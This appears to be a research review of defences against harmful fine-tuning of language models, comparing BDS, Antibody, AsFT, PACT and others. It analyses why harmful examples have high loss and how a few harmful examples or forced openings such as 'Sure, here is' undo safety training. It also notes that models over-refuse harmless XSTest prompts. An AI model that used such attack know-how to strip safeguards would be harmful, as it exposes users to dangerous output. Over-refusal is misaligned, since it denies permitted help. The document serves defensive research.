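Comparisons with Booster cannot show what the weights contribute, because the two methods also differ in when they use the alignment data. Booster finishes its safety training before it sees the upload, whereas BDS trains on both datasets together. The only direct test of the weights is the ablation at p = 0.3, shown here beside Booster:

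| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 40.6 | 92.1 |
| Joint training without weights | 11.2 | 93.7 |
| BDS (joint training with weights) | 1.2 | 93.3 |

Joint training alone accounts for about three quarters of BDS's improvement over Booster. The weights lower accuracy by 0.4 points but provide the rest of the improvement, so the weighting rule is useful when the attack data come from the same source as the alignment data.

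Hu and colleagues did not report results for joint training without weights on the out-of-domain attacks. If joint training alone had scored 20 against RealToxicityPrompts, the drop to 1.9 would be strong evidence that the weighting had picked out the toxic examples. If it had scored 3, the weights would have made little difference, and the result would be almost no evidence about the losses. Booster's score of 28.4 does not help to decide between these possibilities.

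How a method mixes the datasets also seems to matter. Lisa, another defence, alternates between training on the alignment data and training on the upload. It scored 39.1 at p = 0.2, far worse than joint training without weights did at a higher ratio. Hu and colleagues attribute Lisa's weakness to its having no way to reduce the weight of harmful data, but that can't fully explain it, since their own unweighted version has no way to do this either.

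### What transferred

In the out-of-domain test, BDS used the same weighting rule and alignment dataset for both attacks. By default it uses the scalar scheduler, which learns a new set of weights for every upload, so no weights from a BeaverTails attack were available when the AdvBench attack began. The test therefore did not measure transfer in the sense of learning something from one kind of attack and applying it to another.

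Only the neural scheduler can apply what it has learned to a new upload. Hu and colleagues trained one on an SST2 upload and then used it, without further training, to weight new uploads:

| Data the scheduler weighted | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The SST2 upload it was trained on | 1.7 | 93.7 |
| New SST2 data | 2.5 | 93.2 |
| AGNEWS data | 2.8 | 89.2 |

Accuracy on AGNEWS matches the 89.1 that BDS reached when it learned its weights on AGNEWS directly, so the scheduler did not reject news articles just because they differed from film reviews. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence of shared "safe behavior" across benign datasets.

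However, the test changes the benign task and probably not the harmful data. Their general set-up takes harmful examples from BeaverTails, and they mention no other source for this experiment. A scheduler that had only learned to recognise BeaverTails questions and answers would pass. To test transfer between harmful domains, one would train the scheduler on an upload with BeaverTails examples, then have it weight an upload with RealToxicityPrompts examples and the same benign task.

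### The works cited for the claim

Hu and colleagues cite three earlier works to support their explanation, but none was designed to measure the loss of harmful training examples by domain.

The source cited for the claim that harmful data have higher loss under safety-aware models is *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Peng, Chen and colleagues changed the weights of four open-weight models by random amounts and found a "safety basin", a region around each model within which it stays safe. Their landscape plots the attack success rate, which they measured by giving each altered model 80 AdvBench prompts and searching its answers for refusal phrases.

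Models with the same attack success can have different losses on harmful examples. In those tests the models always produced the most probable next token. Suppose one model opens its answer with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with compliance with probability 0.1, while for another model these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both refuse, so their attack success is the same, but the loss on the compliant opening is 2.30 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Models within a region of constant safety may therefore differ greatly in their loss on harmful examples.

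When discussing the out-of-domain test, Hu and colleagues cite a different work for the shared behaviour. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on human preferences between answers and then fine-tuned on example answers. The loss on the preference data rises again during the second stage. They prove that, for some datasets, training in sequence leaves the combined loss above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink to zero however long each stage lasts. They propose interleaving the two objectives, for example by choosing one at random at each step.

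This is relevant mainly to BDS's joint training. It helps explain why training on both datasets at once scored 11.2 without any weights, while methods that finish the safety training first did much worse. It also gives some support to the idea that fitting one dataset can raise the loss on another. It does not settle whether every domain of harmful data has this relation to the alignment dataset.

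The idea of transferable attributes comes from the third work, *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Gu and colleagues wanted to find the web pages most useful for training a language model from scratch. They calculated a quality score for each text in a small sample, trained a model with 125 million parameters to predict the score from the text, and used its predictions to select from a much larger collection. BDS's neural scheduler has almost the same design, including the averaged internal representations and the single final layer. Gu and colleagues' work gives good reason to think that a small model can learn a score for training examples and apply it to new text.

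Their score measures quality, though, and they do not calculate it from the level of the loss. In simplified form, it sums the following quantity over the steps of training:

$$\lambda_{t+1}^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(x_n;\theta_t)$$

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on text x_n at step t, and λ is a target vector that summarises which changes to the model would improve its later performance. The score is the dot product of the two, which is large when the text's gradient points the same way as the target. Two texts with identical losses can therefore have opposite scores. So the work that Hu and colleagues cite for transferable attributes derives them from gradient directions, which BDS does not measure.

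### Direct measurements of loss

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, where they compared losses on harmful and ordinary data before and after fine-tuning. The harmful data were HEx-PHI, a set of 330 instructions in 11 categories. The ordinary data were 200 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on Dolly, with no harmful examples, and measured how often each model answered AdvBench prompts harmfully. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after fine-tuning.

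| Model | Dolly loss | Alpaca loss | HEx-PHI loss | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.07 → 1.14 | 3.36 → 0.98 | 11.35 → 10.10 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.95 → 1.24 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 8.54 → 8.09 | 1.4 → 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.75 → 1.24 | 3.49 → 1.00 | 13.11 → 11.96 | 0.0 → 24.7 |

In all three models, the harmful data had a loss at least three times that of the ordinary data, and the gap widened during fine-tuning. If the same gap exists under BDS, a loss-based weighting would easily separate the two.

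Bach and colleagues report only one average for HEx-PHI, so one category could have ordinary loss while the other ten have very high loss. It is also unclear which text they scored. HEx-PHI is a set of instructions, and their formula covers the whole input sequence, but elsewhere they describe the harmful loss as a measure of how improbable harmful responses are. BDS computes the loss of the response alone, so if their figures are for the requests, they don't directly show how BDS would weight the responses.

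The reported losses are also suspiciously high. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would produce a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, which is lower than the reported 11.35. Qwen's reported loss of 13.11 is also worse than chance, since equal probabilities over its roughly 152,000 tokens would give about 11.9. A safety-trained model can assign very low probability to the first few words of a compliant answer, but it's unlikely to do worse than chance on average over a whole passage of fluent English. The format of the harmful items, or the way they were scored, may have raised these losses.

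Bach and colleagues consider whether the harmful data might simply be unfamiliar text. They calculated the correlation between examples' losses before and after fine-tuning. With LoRA, it was above 0.99 for harmful data in every model, but it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86 for programming tasks, medical questions and reading comprehension. They argue that unfamiliarity would have produced high correlations for these datasets too, and conclude that safety behaviour occupies a distinct region of the loss landscape. The comparison shows that the harmful set behaves differently from the others, but harmless text with losses as high as those of HEx-PHI would be a better control, because high losses might themselves make the ranking of examples more stable. The correlation also compares the same harmful examples at two times, so it doesn't show whether examples from different harmful domains resemble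 one another.

The last column of the table casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' explanation that the high loss comes from safety training. If it did, the loss should fall substantially when that training weakens. Llama-3.1's loss on the harmful data fell by only 5% while its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5%, which suggests that much of the loss had some other source. The result is partly encouraging for a weighting rule, because the gap in loss remained even as the model became less safe.

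Raising the loss on purpose gave a similar result. Bach and colleagues applied gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase a loss, to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model. This raised the harmful loss from 8.8 to 25.9 but lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 25.5% to 24.5%. Their own method raised the loss less, to 15.5, but cut the rate to 3.0%. A model's average loss on harmful data is therefore a poor guide to how safely it behaves, so a harmful score near 1 is weak evidence about the losses in BDS.

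## The view that the loss comes from contradicting a trained refusal

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests gives a high probability to openings like "I cannot". If a training example opens with "Sure, here is" instead, the model gives those words a very low probability, which raises the example's loss. This happens whether the request is about explosives or credit card fraud. Harmful examples from different domains could therefore all have high loss just because each contradicts the trained refusal, even if they have nothing else in common.

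### Loss by token position

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea behind this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training is so easy to undo because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its predictions differed from those of the base model, which has had no safety training, far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

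They argue that training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own answers, and once the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful answer to penalise.

The opening of an answer also strongly affects the rest of it. When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful instructions it answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

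They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and recorded the loss at each token position. At the start, the loss and the gradient were both much larger at the first few positions than at later ones. The model complied with 1.5% of harmful instructions before training, 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. Training therefore changes the model's predictions fastest at the tokens that give a harmful example its high loss, so the high loss can fade within a few steps unless the alignment data maintain it.

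However, a high loss on the opening tokens may not be unique to harmful examples. A chat model asked about a film review may be likely to answer in a full sentence, so a bare "positive" could also have a high loss. Qi and colleagues suggest that early tokens may also help explain why fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety.

To test whether the opening tokens matter causally, they restricted how far fine-tuning could change them. Their training objective multiplies the gradient at token position t by

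$$2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, p_aligned is the original model's probability for the token and p_θ is the current model's. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the current model makes the token more probable than the original did. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the multiplier falls to 0.02 with β = 2 but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1, so training almost stops at positions two to five and continues elsewhere.

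With this restriction, the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the attack works largely by changing the opening. It doesn't show how much the opening contributes to an example's average loss, which is what BDS uses.

### The effect of length

How much the opening contributes to the average loss depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a safety-trained model assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of the first three tokens of a harmful answer and 0.6 to each later token. A benign answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.6 has a mean loss of 0.51, regardless of its length.

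| Length of the harmful answer (tokens) | Mean loss | Difference from the benign answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.43 | 1.92 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

The three unlikely tokens add about 19.2 to the total loss in every row, so they raise the mean loss by 19.2 divided by the number of tokens. At 200 tokens, a slightly less predictable benign answer, with token probabilities of 0.54 instead of 0.6, would have a higher mean loss than the harmful one. Training on harmful examples also reduces the difference in mean loss. If the probability of each of the three opening tokens rises to 0.1, the difference at 40 tokens falls from 0.48 to 0.13.

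If the refusal explanation is right, loss-based weighting should work best on short harmful answers. AdvBench's target answers contain only the opening words of compliance, so their average loss would come almost entirely from those words. We would expect BDS's very low harmful scores against AdvBench under this explanation, but also under the shared-harm view.

Once the model has learned SST2's one-word labels, any paragraph of English, harmful or not, would have a higher loss than those labels. The low harmful score on AlpacaEval is harder to explain by length and difficulty alone, because the benign answers there are also prose.

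Safety training can also suppress harmful tokens later in an answer than the example assumes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Across 200 unsafe answers, the average suppression of tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. A long harmful answer should therefore keep a higher average loss in a model trained with the staged method. Training on the BDS alignment data teaches a model to imitate safe answers, and it isn't clear how far into an answer this training's effect extends.

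### Safety tokens

Qi and colleagues looked at where in an answer safety training acts, while Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked at which words it affects. They gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is safety-trained, and recorded its safe answers. At each position in those answers, they subtracted the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary from the safety-trained model's, then averaged the differences for each token. They call the 50 tokens with the largest averages safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant", along with ordinary tokens such as "or" and a comma.

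They then raised or blocked these tokens while the model was answering harmful prompts:

| Change | Harmful answers, safety tokens (%) | Harmful answers, random tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Raise the 50 tokens | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Block the 50 tokens | 41.5 | 34.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on a small set of tokens. The table's middle row supports this, though pushing a model toward the same 50 tokens at every step might also make its text too empty or garbled to count as harmful. Blocking these tokens has a much smaller effect, at eight percentage points. The tested model also seems to be the base version, because the safety-trained one gave harmful answers to only 3.0% of prompts on the same benchmark before fine-tuning. The table is therefore better evidence that refusal words can make a model safe than that a safety-trained model cannot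 refuse without them.

The effect of harmful fine-tuning on these tokens is more relevant to the loss claim. When Wang and colleagues trained the safety-trained model on school mathematics mixed with AdvBench examples, it became less safe as its average probability for the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell. The tokens' scores dropped quickly at the first four positions of the answer.

The PACT defence adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the safety tokens move away from the original model's. The penalty was much larger on harmful AdvBench examples than on school mathematics, even though PACT has no labels marking which examples are harmful. So predictions for this refusal vocabulary alone were enough to separate the two. This fits the refusal explanation well, but every harmful example in the test answered a request that the original model would normally refuse.

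In PACT, the original model gives a weak safety signal at later positions when it is shown a harmful request and the beginning of a compliant answer, because it predicts that the answer will continue. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in predictions the model made without seeing the request. On an upload of news articles with 10% harmful data, this reduced harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful test prompts, from 51.5% to 10.5%. The improvement is further evidence that much of the signal depends on what comes before a token.

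Protecting only the opening tokens worked less well in their tests. After training on mathematics data with 500 AdvBench examples, 80.0% of answers on HarmBench were harmful with Qi and colleagues' restriction, compared with 94.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 29.5% for PACT. The restriction also cut mathematics accuracy from 81.7% to 56.0%. Because it gave little protection against this attack, which used a different model and five times as many harmful examples as the original test, the first five tokens are probably not the whole explanation.

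### Removing the alignment dataset

If harmful examples have high loss because they contradict refusals, a model that has never learned to refuse should not give them high loss. When Hu and colleagues ran BDS without its alignment dataset, the harmful score was 77.9 at p = 0.1 and 78.1 at p = 0.3, compared with 1.2 in both cases for the full method. They explain that the model doesn't learn to be safe, so harmful examples no longer have consistently high loss and the weights are wrong.

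That explanation is plausible, but the harmful score can't confirm it. Removing the dataset removes both the signal for the weights and all the safety training in the run. The resulting model would probably answer harmful requests even if the weights had excluded every harmful example. The base version of Llama-2-7B that Qi and colleagues tested answered harmful requests in 68.6% of cases without any harmful fine-tuning, although the test prompts were different.

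The ablation also does not favour the refusal explanation over the shared-harm view, because on both views the high loss depends on safety training. The scores are even compatible with the view that harmful text is always hard to predict, with or without safety training, because good weights cannot teach a model to refuse. The missing evidence is the average loss of the harmful and benign examples in the run without alignment data.

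### Antibody

*Antibody*, the 2026 defence that also weights examples, builds the comparison with a refusal into its weighting rule. For each uploaded request x_i with target answer y_i, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal y_r, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

$$r_i=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

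The score r_i is positive if the model assigns a higher probability to the target answer than to the refusal. The weight w_i is a softmax of the scores in one training batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights are concentrated on high scores, and the experiments used τ = 1.

Suppose a batch contains two mathematics answers with scores of 15 and 12 and a harmful answer with a score of −20. With τ = 1, their weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero. With τ = 10, they are about 0.56, 0.42 and 0.02. The lower temperature reduces the harmful answer's weight further, but it also gives one benign answer far more weight than the other.

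This rule can score a difficult benign example more fairly than BDS does. An unusual poem may have a high loss, but its score is still positive if the model assigns an even lower probability to a refusal.

Length can distort this score too. The formula multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so the answer's probability shrinks with every token. A benign answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-probability of about −102. If a refusal of that request has a log-probability of −30, the score is −72. The 40-token harmful answer from the earlier example has a log-probability of about −40. With a refusal at −5, its score is −35, so it would get a higher weight than the benign answer. The derivation avoids this by assuming that all answers in a batch have similar lengths. Averaging over tokens would also reduce the problem.

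In the main experiments, the provider aligned Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on uploads with a harmful ratio of 0.2. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails. Accuracy on AlpacaEval is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Benign task | Harmful score, no defence (%) | Harmful score, Booster (%) | Harmful score, Antibody (%) | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, Antibody (%) |
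|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| AGNEWS | 34.6 | 15.9 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 23.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 61.4 | 58.1 |

Antibody worked very well on three of the tasks and much less well on AlpacaEval. This could be because AlpacaEval's long and varied answers make the scores less reliable, or because training on it lasted 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which gave the harmful examples more time to take effect.

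The weights account for only part of the improvement. An ablation on GSM8K added the components one at a time:

| Components | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Alignment that flattens the loss on harmful examples | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| The same, plus the example weights | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| The same, plus refusal training after a simulated attack | 1.2 | 15.1 |

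Adding the weights cut the harmful score by about two thirds but lowered accuracy somewhat. The refusal training then reduced the harmful score further. We would expect both results if refusals provide a useful signal.

The paper also reports the scores themselves, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than the BDS ablation. Before fine-tuning, harmful examples generally had lower scores than benign ones. Afterwards the gap was wider, and the loss on harmful examples was still high, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it. So, at least for BeaverTails, a safety-trained model favors a refusal over the harmful answer, and this difference can guide the weights.

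The researchers found that the commonly used BeaverTails files had overlapping examples in the alignment, attack and test sets, so they built separate sets. BDS largely follows the earlier set-up. If its data also overlap, some of its harmful examples answer the same requests that its alignment data train the model to refuse. The high loss on those examples would then come from directly contradicting the trained refusals, and would be little evidence about unfamiliar harm.

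### Harmful text that answers no refusable request

Separating the two explanations requires harmful responses to requests the model would normally answer, such as insecure code for an ordinary programming question or dangerously wrong advice about a headache. With these requests, a compliant opening should not produce high loss.

| Training example | Loss if refusal is the cause | Loss if shared harm is the cause |
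|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, compliant answer | High | High |
| Ordinary request, harmful answer | Ordinary | High |
| Harmless request that sounds dangerous, helpful answer | High if the model would refuse | Ordinary |

The last row matters because safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests. Hu and colleagues tested a BDS-trained model on XSTest, which includes safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. The model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts, including one about the best way to poison someone in a video game. If the refusal explanation is right and a games company uploaded helpful answers to such questions, BDS would reduce their weight.

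BeaverTails and AdvBench belong mainly in the first row, where the explanations agree. RealToxicityPrompts could belong in the second row, because its prompts are the beginnings of sentences, and continuing a sentence is not obviously something to refuse. High loss on its examples would be strong evidence against the refusal explanation.

Whether they belong there depends on how Hu and colleagues built the training examples, which they don't describe. They may have used each opening as the request and a toxic continuation as the target answer. Or they may have added an instruction to write something offensive, which a model could refuse. Even a bare opening might prompt a refusal if it contained a slur or a threat, especially from a model that refuses a fifth of the safe XSTest prompts.

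BDS's low harmful scores against RealToxicityPrompts therefore don't show which explanation is right. A researcher could test this by measuring how often the safety-aware model refuses each prompt and, among the prompts it rarely refuses, comparing the loss of toxic and harmless continuations of similar length. A clear difference would be evidence that the loss comes from more than contradicting a refusal.

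### The shared-harm reply

Someone who believes that harmful examples from different domains have something in common can accept almost everything above and still ask why the refusals generalise. If a model trained on BeaverTails refusals also gives high loss to AdvBench examples, it must represent something that the new requests share with the old ones. This shared feature might raise the loss by leading the model to refuse. The two explanations would then describe the same process at different levels, which is reasonable given research on a refusal direction in activations.

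There is also some evidence that a model can still represent its answer as harmful after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the later the marker was placed.

But the signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens than at the inserted marker. Loss depends on the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so a model could represent a text as harmful and still predict its next word easily. Proponents of the shared-harm view therefore have good reason to examine the model's internal representations, but little reason to expect high loss when there is no refusal to contradict.

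Bach and colleagues' measurements are also hard to explain by refusal alone. In the 40-token example, making the three opening tokens as predictable as the rest would lower the mean loss by 0.48. Llama-3.1's loss on harmful data fell by a similar amount, 0.45, as its refusals weakened. A drop of this size could therefore be enough to remove a refusal, but it would leave a loss of about 8 unexplained. Shared harm might explain this remaining loss, unless the loss is an artefact of formatting or scoring.

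## The view that harmful training data share a direction inside the model

On this view, a model has a general tendency toward harmful behaviour, and harmful training data from any domain strengthen it. Training on bomb-making instructions, toxic sentences or insecure code would then change the model in much the same way, regardless of the loss on each.

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, which is a good reason to take the view seriously. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on ten examples from a dataset of conversations in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The model failed to refuse 0.2% of 520 AdvBench instructions before fine-tuning and 85.2% afterwards. Ten examples can't cover the subjects of 520 instructions, so the fine-tuning must have changed something that the model uses for most of those subjects.

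Researchers have looked for a shared direction in the model's weights, in the gradients of single examples and in the activations. They have mostly measured directions and behaviour rather than the loss on each example.

### Random and worst-case changes to the weights

The safety basin is a result about weights. To find it, Peng and colleagues chose a direction in the space of all the model's weights, moved the model along it in small steps and measured the attack success rate S at each step:

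$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\,\hat d)$$

They drew the direction at random and scaled it in each layer to match the size of that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 means a change a tenth as large as the weights. Llama2-7B-chat, Llama3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B all stayed about as safe as before over a range of α and then suddenly became unsafe, while their scores on tests of general knowledge declined gradually.

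The basin is consistent with unsafe directions being rare, but it doesn't reveal one. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights. Even a large random change hardly moves the model along any particular direction, so random tests could easily miss a very sensitive one. They could just as easily miss a thousand unrelated unsafe directions, because a thousand is still tiny compared with seven billion.

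Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, compared random directions with the most damaging one they could find using gradient-based training. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Each ability had its own basin along random directions, but every model's performance dropped abruptly along the most damaging one. Their vertical axis shows a test score, rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and not the loss on any text, despite the paper's title.

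Their theory gives some idea of how different the two cases could be. They estimate that Qwen2.5-7B keeps a safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Over seven billion weights, that noise moves the model a total distance of about 250. For a move of length d in *any* direction, they can guarantee only that the safety score, averaged over the same noise, stays above

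$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\frac{d}{0.003}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and 0.24 at 0.006. The guarantee therefore runs out at a distance tens of thousands of times shorter than a random step that the model survives. It's only a lower bound, so the real model may tolerate more, but it leaves plenty of room for a few dangerous directions among many safe ones.

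The worst direction is a poor candidate for a shared *unsafe* direction, however, because moving along it ruined mathematics, coding and general knowledge along with safety, which makes the model broken rather than malicious. Chen and colleagues also followed the direction in which harmful training moves a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench for ten steps, then extended the resulting change well past the point where training had stopped. The model lost all its abilities and answered only with phrases like "Sure, here is". AdvBench's target answers consist of openings like these, so the direction seems to lead toward repeating the training data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, also gave a narrower and sharper basin than a random direction did, so a steep drop isn't unique to harmful data.

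Peng and colleagues also tracked harmful training, but without extending it. They drew a line from the original Llama2-7B-chat to the version they had trained on 100 harmful examples, and marked the model's position along it after each of the five passes over the data. The model moved further from the original with each pass and eventually left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and failed to refuse only 0.2% of the AdvBench instructions, compared with 95.4% after training on the harmful examples alone.

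This is a clear picture of how safety is lost, but it doesn't show that harmful data share a direction, because any training run moves a model along the line between its own start and end points. Testing for a shared direction would require training a second model on a different kind of harmful data and measuring how far it moves along the first model's line.

### The alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, started from the safe side, also in weights. Developers of open models often publish a base model along with the safety-trained one, and subtracting one set of weights from the other gives an alignment direction:

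$$d_{\text{aligned}}=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

They then measured how far they could move three models along this direction, and along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update, before the models became unsafe. The last column of the table gives the ratio between the two distances.

| Model family | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction | Ratio |
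|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call the result a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in the other. The asymmetry is large and appears in all three families. The long direction is also limited, because moving far enough backward along it turns the safety-trained model into the base model. The table does not include harmless fine-tuning. If training on news articles used up the tolerance almost as fast as training on harmful data, the thin direction would have more to do with fine-tuning in general than with harm.

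Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 examples and compared the harmful updates with the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are mainly at right angles to the alignment direction.

That is true, but updates can all be at right angles to the alignment direction without resembling one another. If the alignment direction were straight up, every horizontal direction would be at right angles to it, and one harmful dataset could push the model north while another pushed it east. In a real model, the space at right angles to one direction has billions of dimensions, and any random direction lies almost entirely within it. Peng and colleagues found random directions safe over a wide range, so most of this space must be harmless, and the dangerous part must be much smaller.

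Yang and colleagues did not compare the harmful updates with one another, although they had most of what they needed to do so. Their data came from five datasets, including AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench. LoRA stores each update as a product of two small matrices, and the comparison has to use the products because doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the update unchanged.

A test of this view would have to allow for a shared subspace as well as a single shared line. Suppose two runs on one harmful dataset change the weights by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and a run on another harmful dataset changes them by (1, 1, 0, 0). The third change has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of the others, but it lies entirely in the plane they span. In a space of billions of dimensions, an overlap like this would almost never occur by chance. The overlap would count as evidence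 about harm only if harmless datasets overlapped less than harmful ones.

### Training that stays near the alignment direction

Yang and colleagues turned the alignment direction into a defence, called AsFT. It splits each change to the weights, ΔW, into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and adds a penalty on the second part to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert C^{\perp}_{\text{harm}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

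Here C⊥ removes the component along the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the alignment direction were (1, 0) and the update (3, 4), the method would not penalize the 3 and would add a penalty of 16λ for the 4. Unlike BDS, AsFT does not weight individual examples or need an alignment dataset.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with uploads of 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from AGNEWS. The dataset in the first row is named "Harmful".

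| Harmful data | Harmful score, no defence (%) | Harmful score, AsFT (%) | Accuracy, no defence (%) | Accuracy, AsFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| AdvBench | 11.2 | 1.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| BeaverTails | 37.2 | 14.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 |
| HarmBench | 5.2 | 2.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

One geometric rule lowered the harmful score on all four sources without using any harmful data in advance. We would expect this if harmful updates shared a region that the penalty blocks. But the penalty may work more simply, by keeping the model close to where it started in every direction. With a cosine similarity of 0.00063, less than a millionth of an update's squared length lies along the alignment direction, so penalising the rest is almost the same as penalising the whole update.

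Yang and colleagues' ablation doesn't rule this out. They penalised the part of the update along the alignment direction, and the harmful score stayed high at every penalty strength, but that part is very small, so there was little to penalise. A better control would penalise the total size of the update, with the strength adjusted to give the same accuracy. Lisa, which also limits how far the model drifts, had a harmful score of 16.8, compared with 4.0 for AsFT. This is some evidence for AsFT's geometry, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

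A variant of AsFT, designed for cases where the base model isn't available, is more relevant to a shared direction. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers training toward the space at right angles to them. Across five upload sizes, from 500 to 2,500 examples, its average harmful score was 9.0, compared with 14.8 without a defence and 3.2 for standard AsFT. So directions from one set of harmful data did help to block a later attack. If the two sets came from different domains, this would be direct evidence of a shared direction in the weights, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did. Their standard method avoids relying on a purely harmful direction, as this is hard to identify, partly because harmful data vary so much.

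### Gradients of unsafe requests

Gradients allow the most direct comparison of training examples. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) used gradients to detect unsafe requests. They paired each request with the answer "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss for Llama-2-7B-chat without changing the model. They found that the gradients for unsafe requests point in similar directions in certain parts of the model, while those for safe requests don't.

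The method starts from just four reference prompts. The unsafe ones asked for fake news and, in a longer prompt telling the model to drop its ethics, for pornography. The safe ones asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets. Xie and colleagues then:

1. cut the gradients into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices;
2. averaged the two unsafe gradients in each slice to get a reference;
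3. computed the cosine similarity of every prompt's gradient with that reference, and kept the slices where the average for the unsafe prompts exceeded the average for the safe ones by more than 1.

The last condition is strict. A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the gap can be above 1 only if the safe prompts' gradients in that slice point away from the reference on average. About 12% of rows and 4% of columns met this condition. But the reference includes the unsafe gradients it is compared with, which makes them look more alike than they are. For example, two vectors of equal length at right angles each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average. With millions of slices to choose from, some would also pass by chance.

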